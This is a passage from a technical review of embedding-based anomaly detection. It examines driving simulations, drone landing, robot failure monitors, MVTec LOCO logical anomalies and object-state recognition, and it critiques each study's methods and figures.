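With Mistral, a language model of 7 billion parameters, the detector flagged 95% of the driving anomalies at a false alarm rate of 5%. When the nominal set contained only other routes, it flagged 96%, but the false alarm rate rose to 19%. Sinha and colleagues overstate this result when they describe the approach as unaffected by differences in visual appearance. Still, CLIP's false alarm rate rose from 5% to 57%, so using text removed much of the sensitivity to new streets. Descriptions such as "a traffic light near the road" or "a tea towel on a rail" stay the same when the street or kitchen changes.

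These figures depend on correct descriptions. Before embedding the list of objects, Sinha and colleagues deleted false detections and added any anomaly that OWL-ViT had missed. With the unedited lists, Mistral's average accuracy was 0.70 instead of 0.94. OWL-ViT often described a real stop sign in the simulation as "an image of a stop sign", which made the descriptions of normal scenes much like those of the billboard scenes. Some of this is due to the artificial graphics, and a better object detector should make fewer errors on real photographs. Still, the 95% measures whether the text embedding reacts to an anomaly that the text already mentions.

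#### Why the relation has to be in the text

A monitor that compares text embeddings can detect swapped objects only if the text says where they are, as in "a tea towel on the burner". Suppose the robot's nominal image shows a tea towel on the rail and a pan on the burner, and in the new image the tea towel is on the burner and the pan hangs from the rail's hook. If the object detector returns only names in alphabetical order, both images produce the text "burner, pan, rail, tea towel". Identical texts have identical embeddings, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1 and no language model, however large, can distinguish them.

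A person or model therefore has to recognise the relation between objects before the text is embedded, which moves the binding problem from the stored embeddings to the description. In the driving experiments, OWL-ViT chose from a prepared vocabulary that paired objects with phrases such as "near the road". Like CLIP, OWL-ViT matches images with phrases, and CLIP's weakness on spatial captions is a reason to doubt that OWL-ViT would reliably choose between "on the burner" and "beside the burner".

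Even a correct description does not guarantee detection. MPNet, a language model about one sixty-fourth the size of Mistral, received the same edited descriptions and flagged only 69% of the anomalies at the same false alarm rate. Its accuracy fell as the number of objects in the scene grew, while Mistral's stayed fairly steady. An odd phrase apparently affects MPNet's embedding less when there are many ordinary phrases around it, much as an added object affects an image's embedding less when the scene is crowded.

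#### Warehouses and the value of variety

Sinha and colleagues also ran larger tests using only text, so there were no images to misread. One was set in an imagined warehouse where a robot sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Its 1,551 scenes combine phrases about the belt and its surroundings. The anomalies include hazardous objects on the belt, such as a leaking bottle of bleach, and bad combinations nearby, such as two forklifts colliding.

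The forklifts are a clear example of familiar objects in a wrong relation. Many other anomalies are easier because a single phrase, such as "a smoking lithium battery", is alarming or unusual on its own. The reported accuracy combines both kinds, so a detector could do well on this test by reacting to unusual words.

The study varied the nominal set in two ways. First, it added more normal scenes at random, and accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, roughly as the logarithm of the number of scenes. Second, it increased the share of normal concepts that the set contained, and accuracy rose roughly in a straight line. A concept can be an object or a relation, so "ice", "helipad" and "icy helipad" are three concepts. When the set contained all the normal concepts, the choice between nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance made little difference for most of the language models.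 When it contained few of the concepts, the single nearest neighbour and the Mahalanobis distance did poorly.

This suggests that one image of each ordinary arrangement in a home would help the robot much more than ten thousand more images of the same tidy worktop. But a home has many ordinary arrangements, and because relations count as concepts, the robot needs to have recorded the towel on the worktop, on the chair and on the floor. Otherwise, the first time the towel is in one of these harmless places, it will look as anomalous as a towel on the burner.

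#### Drones on the landing box

The experiment closest to the towel on the burner used a real robot, a small drone that had to land on a red box. A bicycle tyre, a football, a drill and other objects were scattered on the floor of the room. The normal images included other drones sitting on the ground. In the test, one of those drones was on the red box instead. The detector flagged it, and a slower language model then chose a blue box as the alternative landing place. When there were drones on both boxes, the model chose to have the landing drone hover in a holding area.

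Here the object was familiar, but its position made it an anomaly. Sinha and colleagues built the store by taking every distinct phrase that OWL-ViT had produced in normal flights and embedding every possible combination of up to four of them. This makes the result more convincing, because no mixture of familiar phrases could then be new, which rules out co-occurrence as the cause. The alarm had to come from a phrase that the store lacked, one describing a drone on the red box.

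The experiment also had advantages that a home would not offer. OWL-ViT could use phrases such as "on the red box" because the designers knew that the landing box mattered. The equivalent in a kitchen would be to tell the object detector in advance to report anything lying on the burner, and a simple rule could then raise the alarm without any embedding. The designers also set the threshold using examples of anomalies, including objects placed on the box, so that it would detect at least 90% of them. The landing trials demonstrate a few scenarios and do not give a detection rate.

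### Searching patch by patch

Ronecker and colleagues returned to images, but they embedded patches with DINOv2 instead of whole views with CLIP. They used the same simulated scenes, including the strange objects. One version of their detector compares each of the 256 patches in an image with the patches in the nominal set. The other uses an object detector and a segmentation model to outline each object, then averages the patch embeddings inside the outline, so that it compares objects with objects. Both versions then filter out very small flagged regions, which are mostly noise.

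The printed formula for the score does not match this description. It reads

$$s = -\max_{i}\,\max_{j,k}\, \cos\big(e^{(j)}, e_i^{(k)}\big)$$

where $e^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th patch of the new image and $e_i^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th patch of the $i$-th stored image. The maximum runs over the patches of the new image too, so the best-matching patch decides the score for the whole image. If 255 patches of road and sky match the store at 0.97 and a patch showing a boat matches at 0.40, the score is −0.97 and the image passes as normal. The method described in the text, with its heat maps and located alarms, needs a separate score for each patch:

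$$s_j = -\max_{i,k}\, \cos\big(e^{(j)}, e_i^{(k)}\big)$$

The boat's patch then scores −0.40 and stands out. The results below make sense only with this second version, so the printed formula is presumably a mistake.

The table gives the detection and false alarm rates with the filter switched on.

| Scene | Patches: detected | Patches: false alarms | Objects: detected | Objects: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
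| Unseen object | 57% | 33% | 37% | 18% |
| Traffic light on a truck | 37% | 38% | 54% | 17% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 4% | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| All scenes | 36% | 36% | 44% | 17% |

The patch version does best on unseen objects and almost completely misses the stop signs on billboards. Ronecker and colleagues conclude that it responds mainly to visual novelty. Billboards and traffic lights also occur in the normal scenes, so their patches have close matches in the store, as the geometric model would predict. In the truck scenes, the patch version sometimes flagged the Cybertruck, which was absent from the nominal set, but not the traffic light on it. Its false alarms often fell on unusual buildings or clumps of vegetation.

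The detection rate of 4% is probably lower than the false alarm rate of 33% because the study counts the two differently. It defines a detection as a flagged region that overlaps the true anomaly by at least 0.3, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. On a normal image, any flagged region counts as a false alarm. If the detector flagged only a bush near a billboard with a stop sign on it, the image would count as a miss. The detector may therefore have raised alarms on many more than 4% of the stop-sign images, but not because of the stop sign.

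Comparing whole objects helps with the trucks and the billboards. In the traffic-light scenes, detections rise from 37% to 54% while false alarms fall from 38% to 17%, and the flagged region more often includes both the truck and the light. For stop signs on billboards, only the object version does appreciably better than nothing, but it detects only 17% of them, not far above its false alarm rate of 11%. On unseen objects, the patch version remains better even after allowing for its extra false alarms. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, is 0.56, against 0.45 for the object version.

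The object version's gains on trucks and billboards do not show that it registers combinations. The Cybertruck was just as unfamiliar to this version. The average taken within the outline of a billboard with a stop sign printed on it differs from that of any other billboard, so the detector may be reacting to a new poster. Ronecker and colleagues warn that examining embeddings in isolation may lose the context that makes a combination wrong, and they suggest linking objects in a graph. Inspection researchers have developed scores that take relations between objects into account.

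The unseen objects and the trucks with traffic lights had the highest scores, while the stop signs on billboards scored close to ordinary objects, so no single threshold suited all three. If the owner of a household robot set its threshold using an obvious intruder, such as a parrot, a misplaced towel could score too low to be flagged.

### Why the two studies disagree

On closely related scenes, one study reports detecting 86% of anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate, while the other reports detecting 36% with a 36% false alarm rate. The studies differ in at least four ways.

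The first difference is the encoder and what it embeds. CLIP produced one embedding for the whole view, and DINOv2 produced 256 patch embeddings. In the geometric model, adding a familiar object to a known view affects the whole-image score but not the patch score. This could explain much of the gap on the billboard scenes, even if both encoders were equally good.

The nominal sets also differed. CLIP's good result relied on normal images from the same routes. Ronecker and colleagues describe their nominal set as small and blame some false alarms on scenery it underrepresents. That makes their test more like CLIP's second condition, where false alarms reached 57%, and compared with that, the 36% no longer looks unusual.

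The studies also set their detection thresholds differently. Sinha and colleagues' leave-one-out procedure can set the threshold too low on video, which would make any added object easy to detect. Ronecker and colleagues avoided this by leaving out whole recordings, and chose the final thresholds by trial. They also required the alarm to be in the right place, a requirement that didn't apply to CLIP's alarm because it covered the whole image.

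Neither study changes these factors one at a time, so the results do not show that CLIP is better than DINOv2 at noticing wrong combinations. An informative repeat would run both encoders on whole images with the same store and threshold rule. The similarities between the studies are more useful for a home. Both detectors reacted strongly to scenery they had not recorded, and neither study shows that its detector reacts to a familiar object's relation to its surroundings, separately from reacting to the object being added or looking new.

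### Monitors for robot arms

Robots that handle objects work in scenes with boxes, chairs and cups, but their monitors are usually designed to predict whether the robot's policy is about to fail. Researchers change the scene to provoke failures and count how many the monitor predicts. An alarm during a successful run therefore counts as a mistake, even if the scene was new.

In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, two simulated arms fold the three lids of a box shut. The monitors store embeddings from 50 successful runs, compare each new observation with them and add up the scores over the run. In the difficult trials, the box's proportions were outside the range of the training examples, but the robot still closed it 41% of the time. Monitors based on CLIP, on another image encoder called ResNet and on the policy's own encoder flagged all of these runs, including the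 successful ones. With ordinary boxes, the CLIP monitor flagged only 5% of the successful runs.

The monitors detected novelty very well but predicted failure poorly. The only novelty was the size of a familiar object. In the failed runs, the policy's encoder took 1.6 seconds on average to raise the alarm, CLIP 8.2 seconds and ResNet 15.5 seconds, in a task with a limit of 24 seconds. The slower two probably raised it because scores were added up across images, so a difference too small to trigger an alarm in one image could do so after a hundred. Adding up scores could also help detect a towel that stays on the burner, since it averages out blur and other flicker between images. However, evening light or a moved chair lasts as long as the towel and would add up in the same way.

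In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) add up only the most recent anomaly scores, because failed runs tend to last longer and so build up larger totals over a whole run even if no single moment looks odd. To measure novelty, they use embeddings from the policy's own image encoder. They train one network on successful runs to reproduce the outputs of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The anomaly score is the size of the trained network's error, which grows on embeddings unlike those in training.

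Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only if this score is high and the robot's planned movements are also uncertain. Across five tasks, the combination predicted failures with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on failures and on successes) of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the novelty score alone. Requiring both conditions is sensible for predicting failure, but it could prevent an alarm that a household needs. For example, a robot that has practised putting pans on a burner may have no uncertainty in its planned movements even when a towel is lying on the burner.

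The table lists what changed in these tests and in the two earlier ones that involved objects within a robot's reach.

| Study | What was new in the test |
|---|---|
| *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* | Size and proportions of a T-shaped block and of a box; position of an object to be covered with a cloth; starting pose of a chair |
| Römer and colleagues | Sizes of blocks and positions of their targets; shape and twist of a rope; the T-shaped block and the chair from the study above |
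| *Adapting by Analogy* | A black cloth over the table; unfamiliar objects such as a battery, a pencil and crisps |
| Elhafsi and colleagues | One extra object, often familiar from other tasks |
| Sinha and colleagues | A familiar drone on the landing box; an unseen keyboard on the ground |

*Adapting by Analogy* gives some idea of how a change of background affects such a detector, though it includes no rearrangement of familiar objects. The robot asks a person for help when the policy's embedding matches its stored examples poorly, and keeps asking while it is unsure which movement to choose. On the ordinary table, it asked an average of 2.1 times per run while putting a familiar pen into a mug, and 3.4 times with an unfamiliar battery. With the same pen and the black cloth over the table, it asked 4.3 times. These counts combine both reasons for asking, so they are not detection rates,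 but they fit the pattern from the driving tests, in which new surroundings matter at least as much as a new object.

Among the tests with image-like input, the covered object and the chair come closest to rearrangement, since the objects stay the same and one of them starts in a new place. Römer and colleagues tested several embedding-based scores on the chair recordings. A score based on the distance to the nearest cluster of stored embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, apparently because it flagged almost every run immediately. A score from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), which learns the distribution of embeddings in successful runs, reached 0.92, and the random-network score reached 0.80.

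So a policy's own embeddings can carry a signal related to a misplaced chair. This is expected because the policy needs to locate the chair to push it, so training favors an encoder that records the chair's position. The same training gives the encoder no reason to record where a towel lies if the task involves only the pan. The scores were also judged on whether the chair ended up under the table, so part of the 0.92 may reflect what happened after the robot started pushing the chair off course. More recent monitors, including *PATCH* (2026), *ContactGuard* (2026) and *ReAP* (2026), also take the robot's actions into account, so they are further from testing whether a still image of a room looks wrong.

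None of the tests in the table swaps two familiar objects while keeping everything else the same. Pushing a chair 30 centimetres to the left changes its position but doesn't put it in a new relation with another object, as dropping a towel on a burner does. Only the test with the drone on the landing box involves that kind of relation, and there the detector received it as a phrase.

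## Do inspection tests with wrong counts, pairings and placements show the same blindness?

Robot studies contain few anomalies made up entirely of familiar objects, but factory inspection has hundreds of them. For example, an inspection system must detect that a food tray holds three oranges instead of two oranges and a peach, even if all three oranges are perfect. The standard test of this ability, MVTec LOCO, appeared in 2022 and has 3,644 images in five product categories (Zhang, Xu and Zhou, 2026, *LogiCo*). Detectors learn only from normal images, much as a robot does from its nominal set. Researchers then score them separately on structural anomalies, which are local damage such as a scratch or a stain, and logical anomalies, in which normal parts have the wrong count, pairing or place.

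Efe and Temizel (2026) list the rules of each category in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*. A box of pushpins has 15 compartments with one yellow pin in each. A bag of screws contains two nuts, two washers, a long screw and a short screw, in any position. The fruit on a juice bottle's label must match the colour of the juice. Two cable connectors must be the same type, which determines the colour of the cable between them.

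### The breakfast box

The fifth category, the closest to a household scene, shows a white foam tray with two compartments. The narrow left compartment holds two oranges and a peach in a column, in any order, and the wide right one holds cornflakes above a mixture of banana slices and almonds.

Zhang and colleagues sort this category's logical anomalies into wrong counts, misplaced items and missing items. Efe and Temizel had a language model propose 20 ways to break the rules, which they used to train a detector. The proposals include a third orange in place of the peach, a whole orange in the right-hand compartment, almonds embedded in the cornflakes, and banana slices with no almonds.

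*Hypergraph Normal World Models for Logical Visual Anomaly Detection* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares several embedding-based detectors on the breakfast box. The training set had 351 normal images, and the test set had 102 normal images, 83 logical anomalies and 90 structural ones. DINOv2's embedding of the whole image reached an AUROC of 0.86 on the logical anomalies and 0.67 on the structural ones. Nearest-neighbour matching of DINOv2 patches reached 0.84 and 0.87.

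A detector blind to combinations would score about 0.5 on the logical anomalies, so these results are evidence against the claim that embeddings don't register combinations at all. The whole-image score was also crude, since it appears to treat each number in the embedding separately and ignore the covariances that can reveal an unusual pairing.

The result fits the geometric model described earlier, in which an added or missing object stands out when the rest of the view stays the same. The breakfast box images look much the same because the camera is fixed, the tray is always white, and the contents vary only in their order and exact position. Most of the listed violations also change how much of each food is in the image, so an embedding that recorded only the amounts of orange, peach, almond and cornflake could detect them. Such an embedding would miss the towel on the burner, because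 that placement doesn't change how much of each object is in the image.

The patch result of 0.84 is harder to explain, because in the model every patch of a third orange has a perfect match in the store. One possible reason is that real DINOv2 patches carry some information about their surroundings. Another is that a missing food exposes bare tray where normal images never show it. This second reason would not apply in a kitchen, where a missing kettle exposes only familiar worktop.

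The whole-image embedding may do better on logical anomalies because they are bigger. Swapping a peach for an orange probably alters a tenth of the image or more, whereas structural damage is usually small. Nie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the patch score and their own model's score on logical anomalies, compared with 0.11 on structural ones. Two such different methods would agree like this if both were responding to how much of the tray looks wrong. A fair control would change an equally large area without breaking a rule, for instance by using an unusually green banana.

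With so few test images, an AUROC of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.03. The whole image's small lead over patches on logical anomalies could therefore be due to chance, but the patches' lead on structural anomalies is too large to be explained that way.

### The other categories, and CLIP

Nie and colleagues had data for only this one category, and results from other studies suggest it is an easy one. The table gives the AUROC on logical anomalies for four detectors. PatchCore compares image patches with stored normal ones, using an older network, ResNet. Dinomaly trains a network to reconstruct the DINOv3 features of normal images and uses the reconstruction error as the score. AnomalyCLIP compares the image with learned prompts for normal and anomalous objects. LogiCo, Zhang and colleagues' system, described below, first divides the image into named components.

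| Category | PatchCore | Dinomaly | AnomalyCLIP | LogiCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast box | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Juice bottle | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Pushpins | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Screw bag | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Cable connectors | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The AnomalyCLIP figures come from Efe and Temizel, and the others from Zhang and colleagues. Small gaps between studies mean little. PatchCore's score on the breakfast box, for example, ranges from 0.75 to 0.84 across four of the 2026 papers, perhaps because the researchers prepared the images differently.

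On the screw bag, PatchCore and Dinomaly perform close to chance. A third nut is small, looks exactly like the other two, and lies among parts whose positions differ in every normal image. A missing pushpin changes one compartment out of 15. Many household scenes, such as a cutlery drawer or a cluttered worktop, resemble the screw bag more than the breakfast box because they contain similar objects whose positions keep changing.

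AnomalyCLIP's low scores provide little evidence about CLIP's image embedding. The method uses no images of the product, so it has no information about how many oranges a breakfast box should contain (two). WinCLIP, an earlier detector that also relies on prompts, scored 0.53 on MVTec LOCO in an evaluation that Efe and Temizel cite, but that evaluation did not separate the two kinds of anomaly. Testing the image embedding requires a store of normal images, and such a test exists for a newer benchmark described below.

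The choice of score can matter as much as the encoder. In *UniSLAD*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried two scores on the same ResNet features. Patch matching averaged 0.73 on logical anomalies across all five categories. The second score pooled the patch features into an embedding of the whole image and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the normal images. It averaged 0.91 on logical anomalies without counting anything or identifying parts. On structural anomalies it averaged 0.86, compared with 0.90 for patch matching.

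This is probably the best evidence in the inspection literature that a plain distance score can detect wrong combinations. The covariance matrix may help here because the products follow fixed rules. An orange label always goes with orange juice, just as a lit burner always had a pan on it in the earlier example. Homes have fewer such rules. By comparison, Nie and colleagues got only 0.70 on the breakfast box from a whole-image ResNet embedding with a different pooling method.

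### Scores that compare regions

Ronecker and colleagues suggested a graph of objects for driving scenes. Nie and colleagues built something similar, but their model links regions of the image instead of objects. It needs no training beyond calculating averages and standard deviations from normal images.

DINOv2 first divides the image into 16 × 16 patches. The model then groups these patches into fixed, overlapping regions: quadrants, centre and border, horizontal and vertical bands, and the cells of a 4 × 4 grid. Each region is a hyperedge, which is a link that can join any number of points, and hence the name "hypergraph". Averaging the patch embeddings in region $m$ gives a region embedding $h_m$. For selected pairs of regions, the model also computes the cosine similarity

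$$r_{mn} = \cos(h_m, h_n)$$

From the normal images, it learns the usual value $\mu_{mn}$ of each similarity and its standard deviation $\sigma_{mn}$. A new image's relation score is the average squared deviation over the set $P$ of selected pairs:

$$E_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(m,n)\in P}\left(\frac{r_{mn}-\mu_{mn}}{\sigma_{mn}}\right)^2$$

Suppose the top and middle of the fruit compartment usually have a similarity of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If someone replaces the middle fruit with a pile of almonds and the similarity drops to 0.65, that pair contributes (0.15/0.03)² = 25, compared with about 1 for an ordinary image.

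Five other scores measure deviations in the whole-image embedding, the patch at each position, the similarities between pairs of patches, the histogram of those similarities, and the region embeddings themselves. The model rescales all six scores using normal images and adds them with fixed weights.

This model reaches 0.93 on logical anomalies and 0.72 on structural ones. Without the regions, it reaches 0.90 on logical anomalies. The comparison between regions contributes less than the model's name suggests. That comparison alone reaches 0.86, the same as the whole-image embedding, while the region embeddings alone reach 0.91. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from checking that each part of the tray has its usual contents. One normal image is enough for 0.86, and 16 are enough for 0.92, which again suggests that the normal boxes vary little.

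In the first of two controls, Nie and colleagues shuffled blocks of patch embeddings from the normal test images, which keeps most of the contents but destroys the layout. The total rose for every image, and the average went from 0.67 to 83.8. Adding a little random noise to the embeddings raised the average by only 0.16. This shows that the model is sensitive to layout, but scrambling a tray changes far more than misplacing one fruit. The average for real logical anomalies was 33.2, with a standard deviation of 131, so a few extreme images account for much of it. The researchers also chose how much noise to add, and more would have narrowed the gap between noise and shuffling.

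The second control replaced the regions with random groups of patches. In this rerun, the AUROC on logical anomalies was 0.924 with the real regions and averaged 0.902 with random groups. Random groups did no better than no groups, so the benefit depends on patches in a region being neighbours. The difference is small, but this control is the better of the two because it uses real anomalies.

Fixed regions suit a camera that doesn't move. If a robot stopped half a metre left of its usual place, the region that normally contained the burner might contain the sink, and every similarity involving that region would change.

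### Contents, patches and counts

In *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead combine five scores. Two are based on the overall contents of the image, two on patch matching, and one on counting objects.

The content scores treat an image as an unordered set of $N$ patches. The method picks 1,000 random directions $u_k$ in the embedding space and, for several thresholds $\theta_{k,l}$ along each direction, records the share of patches that fall below the threshold:

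$$\phi_{k,l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[u_k\cdot e_i \le \theta_{k,l}\right]$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th patch, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The second content score uses raw colour patches instead of embeddings. These shares describe how much of each kind of material the image contains. Shuffling the patches leaves the shares unchanged, so a towel and a pan that swapped places would go undetected unless the patch embeddings also reflected their surroundings.

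For the counting score, a person supplies a few object names, such as "screw", "nut" and "washer". A segmentation model, SAM3, outlines every instance it finds, and the method counts them at five levels of confidence. It then measures how many standard deviations each count is from normal and gives unreliable counts less weight. With the published settings, if SAM3 always finds two oranges at all five levels, a third orange adds about 13 to the score. If the number of cornflakes it finds at each level averages 40 with a standard deviation of 15, one more adds about 0.1.

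The five scores have different scales, so the method divides each by the value that 99% of normal images stay below. A rescaled score $\hat{s}_b$ above 1 is then unusual for any of them. The final score is

$$S = \left(\sum_{b=1}^{5}\hat{s}_b^{\,6}\right)^{1/6}$$

The sixth power lets one high score dominate the total. If all five scores are 0.8, the total is 1.05. Raising one of them to 2.0 nearly doubles the total, to 2.01, whereas a plain sum would rise by only 30%, from 4.0 to 5.2.

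The combination reaches 0.89 on logical and 0.96 on structural anomalies, and removing the counting score lowers the logical figure to 0.86. It reaches 0.99 on the breakfast box but only 0.77 on the screw bag, because SAM3 sometimes finds different numbers of nuts in two normal bags with identical contents. On an older benchmark with mostly local damage, adding the content and counting scores to the patch scores reduced AUROC from 0.99 to 0.78. A household detector that checked for more kinds of anomaly could similarly raise more false alarms.

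LogiCo confirms that wrong counts are the hardest errors to detect in the breakfast box. It labels each patch of a DINOv3 feature map with a component name such as "peach" and trains networks on artificial anomalies, which it makes by deleting, replacing, duplicating or partly erasing components. LogiCo at first scored 0.99 on misplaced and missing items but 0.90 on wrong counts. Zhang and colleagues raised the count score to 0.99 by adding a network that examines only the map of component labels. The near-perfect result on misplaced items is encouraging, but each item is allowed in only one area of the tray. A tea towel is allowed in many places, and a detector would have to learn them all.

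### Parts of a single object

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to name-based detectors. Its method, CoOD, uses a language model to name the visible parts of each listed object, such as the body and handle of a cup, and CLIP to locate them in the image.

CoOD adds together two scores, in which higher values mean a more familiar image. The Component Shift Score multiplies CLIP's probability for the object's name by the average probability for its parts. It falls if a part looks wrong. The Compositional Consistency Score checks how the parts fit together. It pairs patches of the new image with similar patches in a normal reference image, then looks for a simple transformation $M$ (a shift, rotation, stretch or slant) that moves the first set of positions onto the second. With $p_i$ and $p_j$ for the positions of a matched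 pair and $z_i$ and $z_j$ for their embeddings, the score is the average over the set $K$ of matched pairs:

$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{(i,j)\in K} e^{-\|M(p_i)-p_j\|^2}\cos(z_i,z_j)$$

A cup photographed from a little further away still fits, because the transformation can shrink it. If the handle is inside the cup, no single transformation puts both the handle and the body in the right place, so the score falls.

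Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of wrong composition. For the first, an image generator drew objects with a part in an impossible position. MCM, the name-based score that most later ones build on, had an AUROC of 0.55, and CoOD had 0.94. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal images, MCM detected 4.5% of these objects and CoOD detected 54%. For the second, they regrouped ImageNet categories that have similar parts in different arrangements. CoOD improved AUROC less on this test, from 0.69 to 0.75.

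The 0.94 probably overstates how much checking composition helps. A faster version of CoOD, which uses the part names but never checks where the parts are, scored 0.81 on the generated images. The prompt also asked for a "surreal industrial design prototype", so the images may be unusual in style too, and a detector could respond to that. On the regrouped categories, the fast version did worse than MCM, so the full version's gain there must come from locating the parts or checking their fit.

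Both tests concern the parts of one object. A cup's handle has a fixed position relative to its body, whereas a towel, a chair and a pan move independently. No single transformation would map the kitchen on one ordinary evening onto the kitchen on another, so applying this score to a whole room would flag almost every rearrangement, harmless or not.

### When the light, distance or background changes

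All the results on MVTec LOCO so far come from images taken in steady light with a fixed camera. Efe and Temizel simulated changes in both. For each test image, they chose at random whether to leave it unchanged, darken it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrink it by 5%, 10% or 15% and fill in the border. None of these changes breaks a rule. The table gives the average AUROC on logical anomalies before and after. CSAD, SALAD and LogSAD are specialised systems that identify components or check rules, and all three still compare the image with normal data.

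| Detector | Original images | Mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| SALAD | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| LogSAD | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| PatchCore | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| AnomalyCLIP | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The two best detectors lost the most. On the breakfast box alone, CSAD fell from 0.96 to 0.60. These losses had two causes. CSAD became worse at telling normal from anomalous images even when all the images had the same change. SALAD still ranked images fairly well within each condition, but its scores shifted between conditions, so a single threshold no longer worked. A robot could correct for such shifts by keeping separate thresholds for day and evening, but this would not fix CSAD's problem.

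PatchCore's score fell only to 0.73 in the darkest images, but it dropped to 0.57 when the image shrank by 15%. A robot would cause the same shrinkage by stopping 1.18 metres from the stove instead of 1 metre. These are artificial edits, and real dim light would also add noise and shadows.

Efe and Temizel's own detector fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, although its training included neither darkened nor shrunken images. An image editor applies the language model's proposed violations to normal photographs, and a classifier learns to tell the edited images from the originals, so the detector doesn't measure distance from normal images. Training on these edits is the visual counterpart of adding "a towel on a burner" to a list of names, and it has the same limitation.

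Huang, Cai and colleagues' *EviRef* (2026) uses photographs of real changes. Their benchmark, VID-AD, has ten scenes, including fruits, dishes, tools and stationery. Each scene is photographed in five conditions: on a white background, on cables, on mesh, in low light and out of focus. A detector gets 50 normal images for each scene in each condition.

One of EviRef's three scores is almost exactly the five-nearest-neighbour CLIP detector that Sinha and colleagues ran on a simulated car. Used alone, it had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for PatchCore on the same scenes. CLIP's image embedding can therefore detect some of these anomalies too, but part of its success comes from unfamiliar objects, such as the tomatoes and potato that replace the usual fruit in some scenes. Huang and colleagues found that the CLIP score contributed about half of EviRef's total when an object was of the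 wrong type, but only 11% when an object was in the wrong place.

The CLIP score depended heavily on the background. When the store contained only images on a white background, AUROC in the other four conditions fell from 0.72 to 0.61. The simulated car had the same difficulty on unfamiliar streets.

EviRef's other two scores use a map of named components, made by matching image features with examples of each component. The occupancy score measures how much of the image each component covers. For every pair of components, EviRef also measures their horizontal and vertical offsets, their distance apart and the ratio of their areas. The relation score is the largest Mahalanobis distance of any pair's four measurements from their normal values. With only white-background images in the store, these two scores fell by just 0.03 and 0.02 in the other conditions, to 0.78 and 0.79. With a store for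 each condition, the three scores together reached 0.89.

Of all these methods, the relation score comes closest to what the towel on the burner requires, because it compares the towel's position relative to the burner with past positions. But if the towel hides the burner completely, the pair is incomplete, and EviRef gives it a fixed distance of 2. An ordinary image would score about the same on four measurements, so the alarm would have to come from the occupancy score.

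The relation score also measures positions in the image, not in the room. EviRef rated one normal photograph, in which a tray of cookies was turned by about 45 degrees, as more anomalous than 86% of the real anomalies in that test. If a robot drove around a kitchen table, everything on the table would appear turned in the same way in its images.

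## Does a familiar object in an unfamiliar state stand out?

A burner left on is in its usual place and only its state is new, so a score based on counts or positions cannot flag it. *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines an object's state as its physical and functional condition or configuration, as visible in an image. Bread can be whole or cut, butter solid or melted, a mug intact or cracked, an oven door open or shut, and a lamp on or off.

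A familiar object in a new state keeps its name, but its appearance may change a lot or hardly at all. An egg cracked into a pan looks nothing like an egg in its shell, whereas a small red light may be the only sign that an electric hob is on. Rearranging objects, by contrast, leaves each one looking much the same.

The geometric model can include this difference. Let each of ten objects contribute a vector of length 1 for what it is and a vector of length $\gamma$ for its state, all at right angles. If one object changes state, the cosines between the new and old embeddings are

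$$\cos_{\text{image}} = \frac{10+9\gamma^2}{10+10\gamma^2}, \qquad \cos_{\text{patch}} = \frac{1}{1+\gamma^2}$$

An obvious change, with $\gamma = 0.5$, gives a cosine of 0.98 for the whole image and 0.8 for the object's own patch. The hob's red light, with $\gamma = 0.1$, gives 0.999 and 0.99. So patch matching, which misses a moved towel, could catch a new state if the object looks different enough and no other stored patch looks the same.

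### Naming the object and naming its state

Newman and colleagues built a test called ChangeIt-Frames from 650 instructional videos of 44 kinds of object, including apples, bacon, chocolate and shoes. Its 25,735 frames show 96 states, all involving irreversible changes such as slicing or melting, so the test has no open doors or lit burners. For each frame, a model chooses among ten captions.

The nine wrong captions come in two versions. The standard version includes other states of the same object, such as "peeled apple" for a whole apple, and fills the remaining places at random. The harder version adds close alternatives, such as "solid chocolate" and "chocolate that is not melted" for melted chocolate.

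A large CLIP model named the right object in about 92% of frames in both versions. It named the right state in 61% of frames in the standard version and 41% in the harder one. The objects have only about two states each, so a model that recognised 92% of them and guessed the state at random would score about 46% in the standard version. The 10% expected from picking one of ten captions at random is therefore too lenient a baseline.

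The harder version partly tests language. "Chocolate that is not melted" contains the word "melted", and CLIP handles negation badly. CLIP could therefore answer wrongly even if its image encoder recorded the state of the chocolate perfectly.

Some of the errors also come from wrong labels. People checked the labels of 1,736 frames and drew a box around the object in each. On these frames, CLIP scored 66% and 46%, and SigLIP scored 79% and 57%. Cropping the frames to the boxes changed these scores by no more than about a point, so clutter is not the main cause of the errors. Cropping did raise CLIP's accuracy at matching colours to shapes from 7% to 94%, and it raised ALIGN's and FLAVA's scores in the harder version by five to seven points.

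### Caption embeddings and image embeddings

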